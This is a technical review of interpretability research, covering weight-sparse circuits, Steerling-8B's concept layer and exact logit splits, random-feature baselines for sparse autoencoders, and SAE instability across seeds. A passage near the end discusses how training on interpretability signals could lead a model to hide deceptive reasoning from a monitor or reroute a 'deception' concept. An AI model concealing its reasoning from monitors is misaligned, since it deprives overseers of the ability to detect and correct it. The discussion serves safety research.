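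Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and applies a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit reflects what the model computes, because the researchers had not used these failures to find the circuit.

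A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns the value, then later uses the name to find that place. On more complicated tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making them sparser at a fixed size worsens their predictions, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that training the model this way is a downside, but that the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

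One possible way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Gao and colleagues changed the quote-type variable in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary.

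### Small circuits and real ones

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. As before, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for things the model did not do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

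Some nodes also changed their meaning when the rest of the model was removed. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit. On another pronoun task, for a kind of sentence not used in the search, the full model gave the right answer a probability of 81 per cent, while many of the circuits gave it almost none. Drori attributes these failures to the search, not to sparse training. The criticism applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values.

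In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They delete one nonzero weight at a time, find the places in a text where this changes the model's predictions most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule by putting the weight back only where the rule applies, which must undo at least 75 per cent of the damage. Putting it back everywhere else may undo at most 25 per cent. The rule must also work on new text and cover no more than half of it.

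A rule passed the test for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model, 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model, and 1.5 per cent in an ordinary model with the same architecture. Because the test measures the effect of deleting a weight, this is direct evidence that sparse training produces more parts that are both describable and used, although most of the nonzero weights still had no rule that passed.

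Sparse training may not be the only way to get sparse circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of existing language models are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. But removing weights may not simplify what a model does. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular without making its computation more modular.

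### Separating labels from timing

AlignSAE and the guided SAE compare SAEs trained with and without labels on the same frozen model, which isolates the effect of labels. Labels made the chosen concepts easier to find and, on simple tasks, easier to control. Drori's pair of models isolates the effect of sparse training without labels, which produced more individual weights whose effect could be described. Koh and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of when labels are used. Their concept layers estimated the labelled concepts more accurately than probes trained on the same labels afterwards.

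These results come from different models and measure different things, so we can't use them to judge whether labels or the timing of feature training matters more. None of these studies varies both in the same model. That experiment would need four systems with the same architecture and training data: an ordinary model with an unlabelled SAE, the same model with a labelled SAE, a model trained with an unlabelled sparse layer, and one trained with a labelled concept layer. Steerling-8B's discovered concepts could not serve as the unlabelled layer, because their losses don't update the transformer. Researchers would also need to match the systems for predictive performance and apply the same interventions to the same concepts in each.

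## Whether an exact breakdown of the output shows how the model computed it

Much of the appeal of a concept layer is that its arithmetic is exact. Guide Labs says in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, that every prediction splits exactly into contributions from concepts, and Madsen and colleagues likewise stress that the split involves no approximation. This is correct as long as the remainder counts as one of the contributions. But the exactness shows less than it may seem to, because almost any way of dividing up the last activation is equally exact.

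### Where the exactness comes from

Steerling-8B's output layer receives the vector k + u + ε: the labelled part, the discovered part and the remainder. Because the logit of token y is this vector's dot product with W_y, it splits into three terms:

ℓ_y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Since k and u are sums over concepts, the first two terms split into one contribution per concept. Labelled concept i contributes a_i(K_i · W_y), which is its strength a_i multiplied by a fixed number that measures how well its vector K_i lines up with the token's vector W_y.

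But ε is defined as h − k − u, so

k + u + ε = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

The output layer therefore receives the transformer's original activation, whatever the concepts are. Removing the concept layer from the finished model and connecting the transformer directly to the output layer would produce the same text. Madsen and colleagues call the concept layer a bottleneck, but it differs from Koh and colleagues' original design, which computes the prediction from the concepts alone.

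The activation (3, 1) from the earlier example gives a token with output vector (1, 2) a logit of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The SAE in that example rewrote the activation as (0.75, 1) + (2, 0), with a remainder of (0.25, 0). A concept layer might instead have a labelled concept (2, 0) at strength 0.9 and a discovered concept (0, 1) at strength 0.5. Its labelled part is then (1.8, 0), its discovered part is (0, 0.5), and its remainder is (1.2, 0.5). For comparison, we can also treat the meaningless vector (−4, 7) as a concept with strength 1.

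| Way of dividing the activation | Contributions to the logit | Remainder's contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.75 and 2 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Concept layer | 1.8 (labelled) and 1.0 (discovered) | 2.2 | 5 |
| Meaningless vector | 10 | −5 | 5 |

All three are exact, so exactness can't tell us which one, if any, matches the pieces from which the model built the activation.

If an SAE reads the same last activation as an additive concept layer, changing a feature's strength while holding the remainder fixed moves the logit by exactly the predicted amount. Both methods would lose this property in an earlier layer. This weakens one of the main arguments against SAEs. Madsen and colleagues say that an additive concept layer satisfies their agreement condition perfectly, while SAEs violate it because a direction that helps to reconstruct an activation need not have a causal role.

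### Setting a concept to zero

The labelled concept contributes 1.8 in the example, which seems to predict that switching it off would lower the logit from 5 to 3.2. Whether it does depends on the remainder:

- If the remainder stays at (1.2, 0.5), the logit falls to 1.0 + 2.2 = 3.2, as predicted.
- If the model recomputes the remainder, it becomes (3, 0.5) and contributes 4. The logit is still 5, so the edit has no effect.
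- If the model leaves the remainder out, only the discovered concept's 1.0 is left, and the logit falls by 4.

The agreement condition holds exactly only in the first case. Steerling-8B's software instead leaves out the remainder when a user sets the strength of a labelled concept. Setting the concept to 0.9, the strength it already had, would therefore lower the logit from 5 to 2.8. The predicted drop of 1.8 is right only if we measure it from 2.8, since the edited model's logit is 1.0. When a user edits only discovered concepts, the software recomputes the remainder, which cancels the edit completely.

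In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) describes an intervention that "wipes out" a concept's contribution at the concept layer, and says that such edits have predictable effects. The intervention does remove the contribution, but the change measured between the outputs before and after it can also include the loss of the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues' main steering method acts earlier, adding a multiple of the concept's unit-length vector to the transformer's activations from a chosen layer onward. This changes h, so it can change the output without changing the concept's strength. In the example, adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the logit from 5 to 6. If the concept's strength stays at 0.9, the whole increase appears in the remainder.

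Suppressing a concept involves pushing the activations in the opposite direction and subtracting directly from the logits of tokens that align with the concept's vector. The size of this subtraction depends on the vector and a chosen setting, not on how active the concept was. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the concept vectors are useful directions, but it doesn't show that the strengths listed in an explanation determine the output.

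### What training adds

The identity would hold just as well for an untrained concept layer, so any reason to prefer Steerling-8B's split has to come from its training. The remainder, ε, makes it difficult for training to provide one, because raising a concept's strength adds something to k and subtracts the same amount from ε. As long as the remainder is complete, the output doesn't change, so the language-modelling loss can't train the concept strengths. Madsen and colleagues recognise the danger that the remainder could account for most of the output, leaving the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

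Dropout on the remainder stops this cancellation. If it deletes the whole remainder in the example, the output layer receives only (1.8, 0.5), and the logit is 2.8 instead of 5. The usual form of dropout deletes each number independently and scales up the rest, so the logit still averages 5 but varies between training steps. Its standard deviation would be about 0.5 at a dropout rate of 10 per cent, and about 1.0 at 30 per cent, the rate Steerling-8B used from mid-training onwards. The model can reduce this noise by shrinking the parts of the remainder that affect the logits, which means moving their information into the concepts.

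Teacher forcing also helps, by giving the output layer the correct labelled part, k*, so that it can learn to use concept strengths that carry no information beyond their labels. At first, though, training also supplies the correct discovered part, u*. The two add up to h, so the concepts again make no difference to the output. The concepts begin to affect the output when the discovered head supplies its own estimate of u* and dropout prevents the remainder from making up the whole difference between h and the sum of the two parts.

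Together, these methods train the model to predict from its concepts when some of the remainder is missing. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs have a similar goal, since their reconstructions must preserve the model's predictions, but training changes only the SAE. Steerling-8B has an advantage here because its transformer can also change the activations to suit the concept layer.

### How much of a logit comes from concepts

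Madsen and colleagues measure how far this training succeeded with a score called concept contribution:

(|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored. The score is an average over predictions on text the model hasn't seen. In the example, it is (1.8 + 1.0)/5 = 0.56.

Steerling-8B's score rose from a low of 0.62 to 0.851 during pretraining. It reached 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after the model learned to follow instructions. The long rise during pretraining is good evidence that the remainder's share shrank. Guide Labs calls the remainder a "small correction term" in its software documentation, which is fair on average, since it makes up about a tenth of the total by this measure.

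The average can still hide cases in which the remainder determines the output. Suppose the labelled part contributes 10, the discovered part −9 and the remainder 4. The logit is 5, but it would be only 1 without the remainder. The score is still 19/23, or 0.83, because it counts the labelled and discovered parts in full even though they largely cancel. The meaningless vector in the table scores 10/15, or 0.67, higher than the sensible concept layer's 0.56.

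This matters for the last increase in the score, because the overlap between the labelled and discovered parts also rose during instruction tuning. If some of that overlap consists of opposing contributions, it could have raised the score without making the remainder less important. The increase during mid-training is easier to interpret, because the overlap fell at the same time and the higher dropout rate encouraged the model to rely less on the remainder.

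Individual concepts can also cancel each other out. The score sums the labelled concepts' contributions before taking the absolute value, so two concepts that contribute 10 and −8.2 count the same as one that contributes 1.8. Contributions can also cancel across tokens in Madsen and colleagues' explanations of whole chunks, which sum each concept's contributions over all the tokens in the chunk. A concept that adds 3 to one token's logit and subtracts 3 from another's therefore appears to have no effect.

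The score also looks at one token's logit at a time, whereas the model's choice depends on the differences between logits. Suppose the main rival to our token has the output vector (1, 0) and therefore a logit of 3. The labelled concept contributes 1.8 to both tokens, so it adds nothing to our token's lead of 2. Half of that lead comes from the discovered concept and half from the remainder. An explanation of why the model ranked one token above another should therefore break down the difference between their logits, which is just as easy to calculate.

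Finally, the score doesn't measure whether the concepts' labels are correct. A model trained without a remainder would score 1.0 automatically, even if all its labels were wrong. The score also combines labelled and discovered concepts, so we can't tell from 0.893 how much of the output comes from concepts whose meanings people fixed in advance.

### Testing whether the output depends on the concepts

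Barbiero and colleagues instead start by requiring that the output stay the same whenever the concepts do. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer.

Derivatives can be used to test whether the output depends on an activation only through the concepts. If it does, a small change to the activation that leaves every concept strength the same must also leave the output the same. This means the output's derivatives with respect to the activation (its Jacobian) must be a weighted sum of the concepts' derivatives. The share of the output's derivatives that such a sum can reproduce measures how close the model comes to meeting this requirement. Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B and found that about 500 of its labelled concepts accounted for most of the output's dependence on the activation.

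This result is informative only because so few concepts were enough to pass the test. Steerling-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 500 random directions would cover about 12 per cent (500/4,096) of the squared length of any given vector, and 4,096 random directions would cover all of it. Since the model has 33,732 labelled concepts, the full set could pass even if every concept were meaningless.

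How the 500 were chosen also matters. If we picked the 500 of 33,732 random directions that best matched a given output, they would cover about half of it instead of 12 per cent. Nearly complete coverage would still be well above chance, but 60 per cent would be only modestly above it. The fairest baseline would apply the same selection procedure to random directions.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the concepts produce the output. The output layer receives h directly, so at the concept layer the logit's derivatives with respect to h are the numbers in W_y. A set of concept detectors could therefore pass by reading the same parts of the activation as the output layer, without contributing to the output.

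### The objection to training on explanations

A post on the LessWrong forum, *Steerling-8B*, objects to the method itself. It describes the model as essentially a diffusion language model with a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. It argues that training the concept strengths to match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. For example, a model that is penalised whenever a monitor detects deceptive reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning from the monitor. The post warns that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

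The comparison with hiding from a monitor seems weak for the current model, Steerling-8B, because its labels describe the training text rather than the model's own reasoning. The concept loss rewards the model for recognising, for example, that a passage is about contract law. This creates no obvious training pressure to conceal how the model chooses its next word.

The worry about causal effect is more serious. A concept head could satisfy the concept loss by detecting contract law accurately while the output layer relied on the remainder for everything to do with contracts. The identity would still hold, and the explanation would list a plausible concept and strength. Madsen and colleagues reply that the concepts lie on the path to the output and that other parts of the training limit the remainder. But a complete remainder would cancel any change in concept strength, so their reply depends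 mainly on the dropout and on evidence that the concepts carry most of the prediction.

The objection would become much stronger if developers rewarded a model based on which concepts it uses to reach a decision, as Madsen and colleagues suggest for future work. A model penalised for using a "deception" concept could behave honestly, or it could carry the same information in its discovered concepts or the remainder. Either response would reduce the labelled concept's reported contribution.

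### Before the concept layer

Even an ideal concept layer would explain only the last step of the computation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had one, it might correctly show that when the model added 36 and 59, an "arithmetic" concept raised the logit for "95", but it wouldn't show the parallel paths that Ameisen and colleagues traced through the earlier layers. The model also uses the last activation to choose the next token, so the concepts there may describe that token more than the reasons for choosing it.

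Madsen and colleagues can relate the output to the words in the prompt with a method called integrated gradients. They move each word's vector in small steps from its masked value to its real value and average the logit's derivatives along the way. They multiply this average by the total change in the vector to get the word's score. If all the words move together and the steps are small enough, the scores add up to the difference between the masked prompt's logit and the real prompt's logit.

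This sum has the same limitation as the split at the concept layer. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if two particular words are present and 0 if they are masked. One model computes x₁ × x₂, so its output is 0 unless both words are present. Another computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each word adds ½ whether or not the other is present. With both words present, integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½ in both models.

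## Whether learned features do better than random ones

Any set of vectors can split a logit exactly, so an exact split is no evidence for the concepts in it. Likewise, if random features score as well as learned ones on a test, a high score doesn't show that the learned features correspond to anything in the model. A null baseline checks for this by replacing the learned part of a method with something random and keeping the rest.

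Suppose learned features score 0.90 on a test, a null baseline scores 0.87, and guessing scores 0.50. Nearly all of the improvement over guessing then comes from something the method shares with the baseline. But if the baseline still learns part of what the full method learns, that learning may explain the shared improvement. The comparison is therefore less informative when the baseline is only partly random.

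### Reconstructing activations with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues first used artificial activations to test whether good reconstruction implies correct features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so the dictionary size and sparsity matched those used to generate the data. They counted a true direction as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

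When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 67 per cent of the variance, but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so it was possible to find the true features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

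These percentages count rare and common features equally. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE that finds only 8 per cent of the features may therefore have found much of what matters for a typical activation. The version with equal frequencies is better evidence against relying on reconstruction, because differences in frequency can't explain the result.

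The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in a real model. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the synthetic setup, because TopK SAEs with random parts also score well on a real language model. This doesn't follow, because if the usual scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones, they also can't show that TopK fails to recover a real model's features.

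### SAEs with random parts

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the activations of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to activate each one, and how strongly.
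- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder vectors, which determine what each feature responds to, are random and never change. The SAE learns its thresholds and dictionary directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

Besides reconstruction and the accuracy of feature descriptions, the researchers tested the features on probing and causal editing. The probing test predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five features that best distinguish it. The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copies some of the feature strengths for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris", using a trained mask to choose which ones. A good edit changes the country but not other facts, such as the language people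 speak in Paris. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the other facts.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs were:

| | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
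| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For feature descriptions, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their headline figures combine the best results of different baselines. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes that close to the fully trained SAE on every measure.

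### How much the near-match has learned

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest overall of the baselines, but it is far from random. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point also has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that component can be set freely in training. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore align with a real feature almost 30 times as closely as a random direction typically would.

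Several such directions can together match a real feature more closely than any one of them does. Suppose nine features each have a learned component of 0.6 along the same real feature, and their remaining random components of 0.8 point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a component of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 along the real feature, but only about √9 × 0.8 = 2.4 perpendicular to it, because the random components partly cancel. The sum's cosine similarity with the real feature is about 0.91, compared with 0.6 for each feature alone.

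Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't have learned meaningful directions. They calculate a probability of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any random starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out a learned direction with a similarity of 0.8 to the feature, but not one with a similarity of 0.6.

Their own results with tighter limits support this objection. The table adds a frozen decoder whose directions were drawn uniformly at random, like the soft-frozen decoder's initial directions. The frozen decoder in the previous table did better at reconstruction because its directions resembled the spread of real activations.

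| Required similarity to the random start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A learned component of at most 0.31 closes about 60 per cent of the reconstruction gap between frozen and fully trained directions, and about three-quarters of the editing gap. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the scores fall between 0.8 and 0.95. The scores fall more between 0.95 and 1, where the directions become completely frozen.

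The same explanation fits another of their observations. After 5 per cent of its training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. They suggest that SAEs mostly learn to combine nearly random directions, but say they haven't confirmed this. The result could equally mean that much of what an SAE learns about directions comes from small movements.

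A simpler explanation for the near-tie in feature descriptions is that the soft-frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder. A description predicts when a feature is active, and that depends on the encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline here, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. The test was also easy, because the passages that should not activate a feature came from a random sample. Harder examples might have shown larger differences between the methods.

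### Scores close to the floor

Some of the other near-ties occur because the fully trained SAE also does badly. An edit that changes nothing would score 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for leaving the other facts alone, an average of about 0.5. The fully trained SAE in the first table scores 0.22 above this baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05.

In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 for editing, and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.53. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed no better than chance, yet its editing score was almost as high, at 0.49, so a tie with a random baseline on this test means little.

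The single-feature probing result supports the researchers' case more strongly. The best feature scored 0.64 with a random encoder and 0.72 after full training. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so finding one good feature for a known concept is weak evidence that the SAE learned that concept.

Across both models, fully trained SAEs beat the frozen versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. The tests used only three training runs per method, so the comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence that the methods are equal. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs themselves. Their results support this criticism, especially for single-feature probing, but do not support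 the idea that fully random features work as well as learned ones.

### SAEs on random language models

Another null baseline randomises the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several random versions. One had the weights from the start of training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the vectors that represent individual tokens or leaving those as trained.

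In one control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared. The same word then had no consistent representation, so the SAE had little chance of finding interpretable features.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, scores on this test overlapped for the trained and random versions, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction was often similar too. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the overall pattern in the two models where the researchers tried it.

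The scores differed more clearly between trained and random models when the models were small. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores differed clearly between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

The description scores were also insensitive to some large differences between SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active features reconstructed activations much worse, but their features were about as easy to describe. However, severely undertrained SAEs scored lower in later layers.

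### What a random model preserves

A random transformer can still produce interpretable features because its input already has structure. Each token has a fixed vector, even if that vector is random. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

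In one random model, for example, an SAE feature in layer 20 was active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company. It is easy to predict when this feature will be active, but it indicates only which token the model received.

The researchers therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is low when one token accounts for most of the activity. It increased in later layers of the trained models, but in random models it generally stayed lower and did not increase. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control's features also had high entropy but were hard to describe. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted a clear description.

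Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may describe a random model correctly. If a model does little more than carry token identities forward, a feature for "Stark" accurately describes its activations. A high description score is therefore not evidence of a learned computation.

A possible objection is that, in chess, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because many meaningful concepts are rare in text, so they already fit the sparsity that SAEs impose. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If Heap and colleagues are right, random models are an especially important baseline for language.

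Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that random SAE parts and random models test different sources of apparent interpretability. Researchers need both baselines. For example, reconstruction quality clearly separates a trained SAE from one with frozen random parts, but it often fails to separate a trained language model from a random one.

### Random words as concepts

Concept bottlenecks face a similar problem when researchers judge them by task accuracy. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score how well each image matched a list of phrases, then trained a linear classifier on the scores. The phrases were either GPT-3 descriptions of features that distinguish bird species or strings of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, the random words were as accurate as the descriptions. With 256 they were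 still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

Random words work because enough arbitrary measurements can determine the whole activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and two meaningless concepts have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot products with the activation are 4 and 2. A classifier whose score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 can compute it from those two numbers as 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.

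Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose a linear classifier on d-dimensional activations has weights w, and a second classifier sees only m random concept readings. On average over random choices of concepts, the smallest squared error with which the second can imitate the first is at most

v(1 − m/d)‖w‖² when m < d, and 0 when m ≥ d

where v is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, the bottleneck loses nothing.

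*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activations occupy only a smaller subspace, the number of random concepts needs to match only that subspace's dimension. The paper also compares random concepts with common sources of meaningful ones on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. With equal numbers of concepts, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with random ones.

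### Making the meaning matter

Limiting how many concepts can contribute to each decision is one way to separate meaningful concepts from random ones, because a classifier that can use only a few readings can't reconstruct the whole activation. Srivastava and colleagues proposed such a limit, but De Santis and colleagues found that it didn't separate the two with the original VLG-CBM labelling method. That method assigns each concept to particular bird species and looks for it only in images of those species. With only one or two concepts per decision, random words reached nearly the accuracy of an ordinary network, because learning a concept labelled this way is almost the same as learning the species.

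De Santis and colleagues then labelled each concept across images of all species. With these labels, real concepts beat random words in their own bottleneck when about three to five concepts accounted for 95 per cent of a decision. With ten or more, the advantage disappeared. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, because random words still did much better than guessing even at low numbers.

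Another option is to divide a classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that a tree with m decisions needs roughly m times as many random concepts as a single layer to preserve accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues directly tested whether concept detectors measure the concepts they are named after, using synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes with known concepts. They trained detectors on labels from several sources. For each source, they compared a classifier trained on the detectors' outputs with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The correct rule works only if the detectors measure the concepts they are supposed to.

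| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy doesn't show how good the concepts are. Using the correct rule instead exposes the failures, and Grounding DINO's concepts barely beat the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing. Average concept accuracy can also be misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any given image and a detector that usually predicts "absent" is often right.

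*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a related control that needs no known rule. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. If its predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test.

### Applying the tests to Steerling-8B

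Steerling-8B has far more labelled concepts than dimensions, so even without the remainder, predicting text well would not be good evidence that its concepts are meaningful. Limiting each token to 160 concepts makes reconstruction harder, but 160 is still large compared with the numbers at which random words performed just as well in the bird experiments.

A more direct test would be to retrain a small version of the model with the Atlas labels shuffled among chunks of text. The overall concept contribution might stay high, because dropout would still train the model to move information from the remainder into its discovered concepts. But the labelled concepts' share should fall, and the tokens they promote should no longer fit their names. Those two measures would therefore be better evidence for the labels than the overall score of 0.893.

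### Which tests separate learned from random features

| Test | Random alternative | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with the same number of active features | Frozen SAE directions or encoder | Yes |
| Reconstruction | Random transformer | Often not |
| Best single feature for a known concept | Frozen SAE directions or encoder | Only weakly |
| Average description score | Random transformer | Not in larger models |
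| Clear descriptions of features active on many tokens | Random transformer | Yes |
| Task accuracy with many concepts | Random words | No |
| Task accuracy with few concepts per decision | Random words | Yes, if the labels don't reveal the class |

A promising further test for SAEs is whether the description of when a feature is active also predicts its effect on the output, as it did for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature. A feature should pass only if its encoder and dictionary direction are both meaningful and the model has learned to use the information. A frozen encoder, a frozen decoder and a random transformer each remove one of these conditions. Running the test on all three, with the same number of features chosen in the same way, would show how often features pass by chance.

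## Whether a model has one correct set of features

Learned features can score clearly better than random ones without being the only good set. If a second run of the same method produces a different set that scores just as well, good scores can't show that either set is the one the model uses.

### The argument from equally good dictionaries

The argument has three premises:

1. If a model has its own set of features, that set depends only on the model, and not on the random numbers or dictionary size that a researcher chose for the SAE.
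2. Researchers can train two dictionaries on the same model that score equally well but contain different features.
3. No other evidence favours one dictionary over the other.

So we have no more reason to treat one dictionary as the model's own set of features than the other. The model might still have its own set, which both dictionaries miss or each partly captures.

One objection is that several descriptions can be true at once. One dictionary might have a feature for dogs and another a feature for each breed, and both could be right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations can coexist if they have different purposes or levels of detail. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both have the same purpose and level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the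 network. By this standard, dictionaries of different sizes need not conflict. The objection is weaker for two dictionaries of the same size trained in the same way, although both could still be accurate but incomplete lists of features.

### Training the same SAE twice

SAE training starts from random numbers, and its loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Different starting points can therefore lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed.

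SAE features come in no particular order, so the researchers paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to give the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

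The share of a typical SAE's features with no counterpart in any other run fell only slowly as runs were added, and was still about 35 per cent with nine SAEs. If every run sampled accurate features from the same modest list, this share should approach zero with more runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

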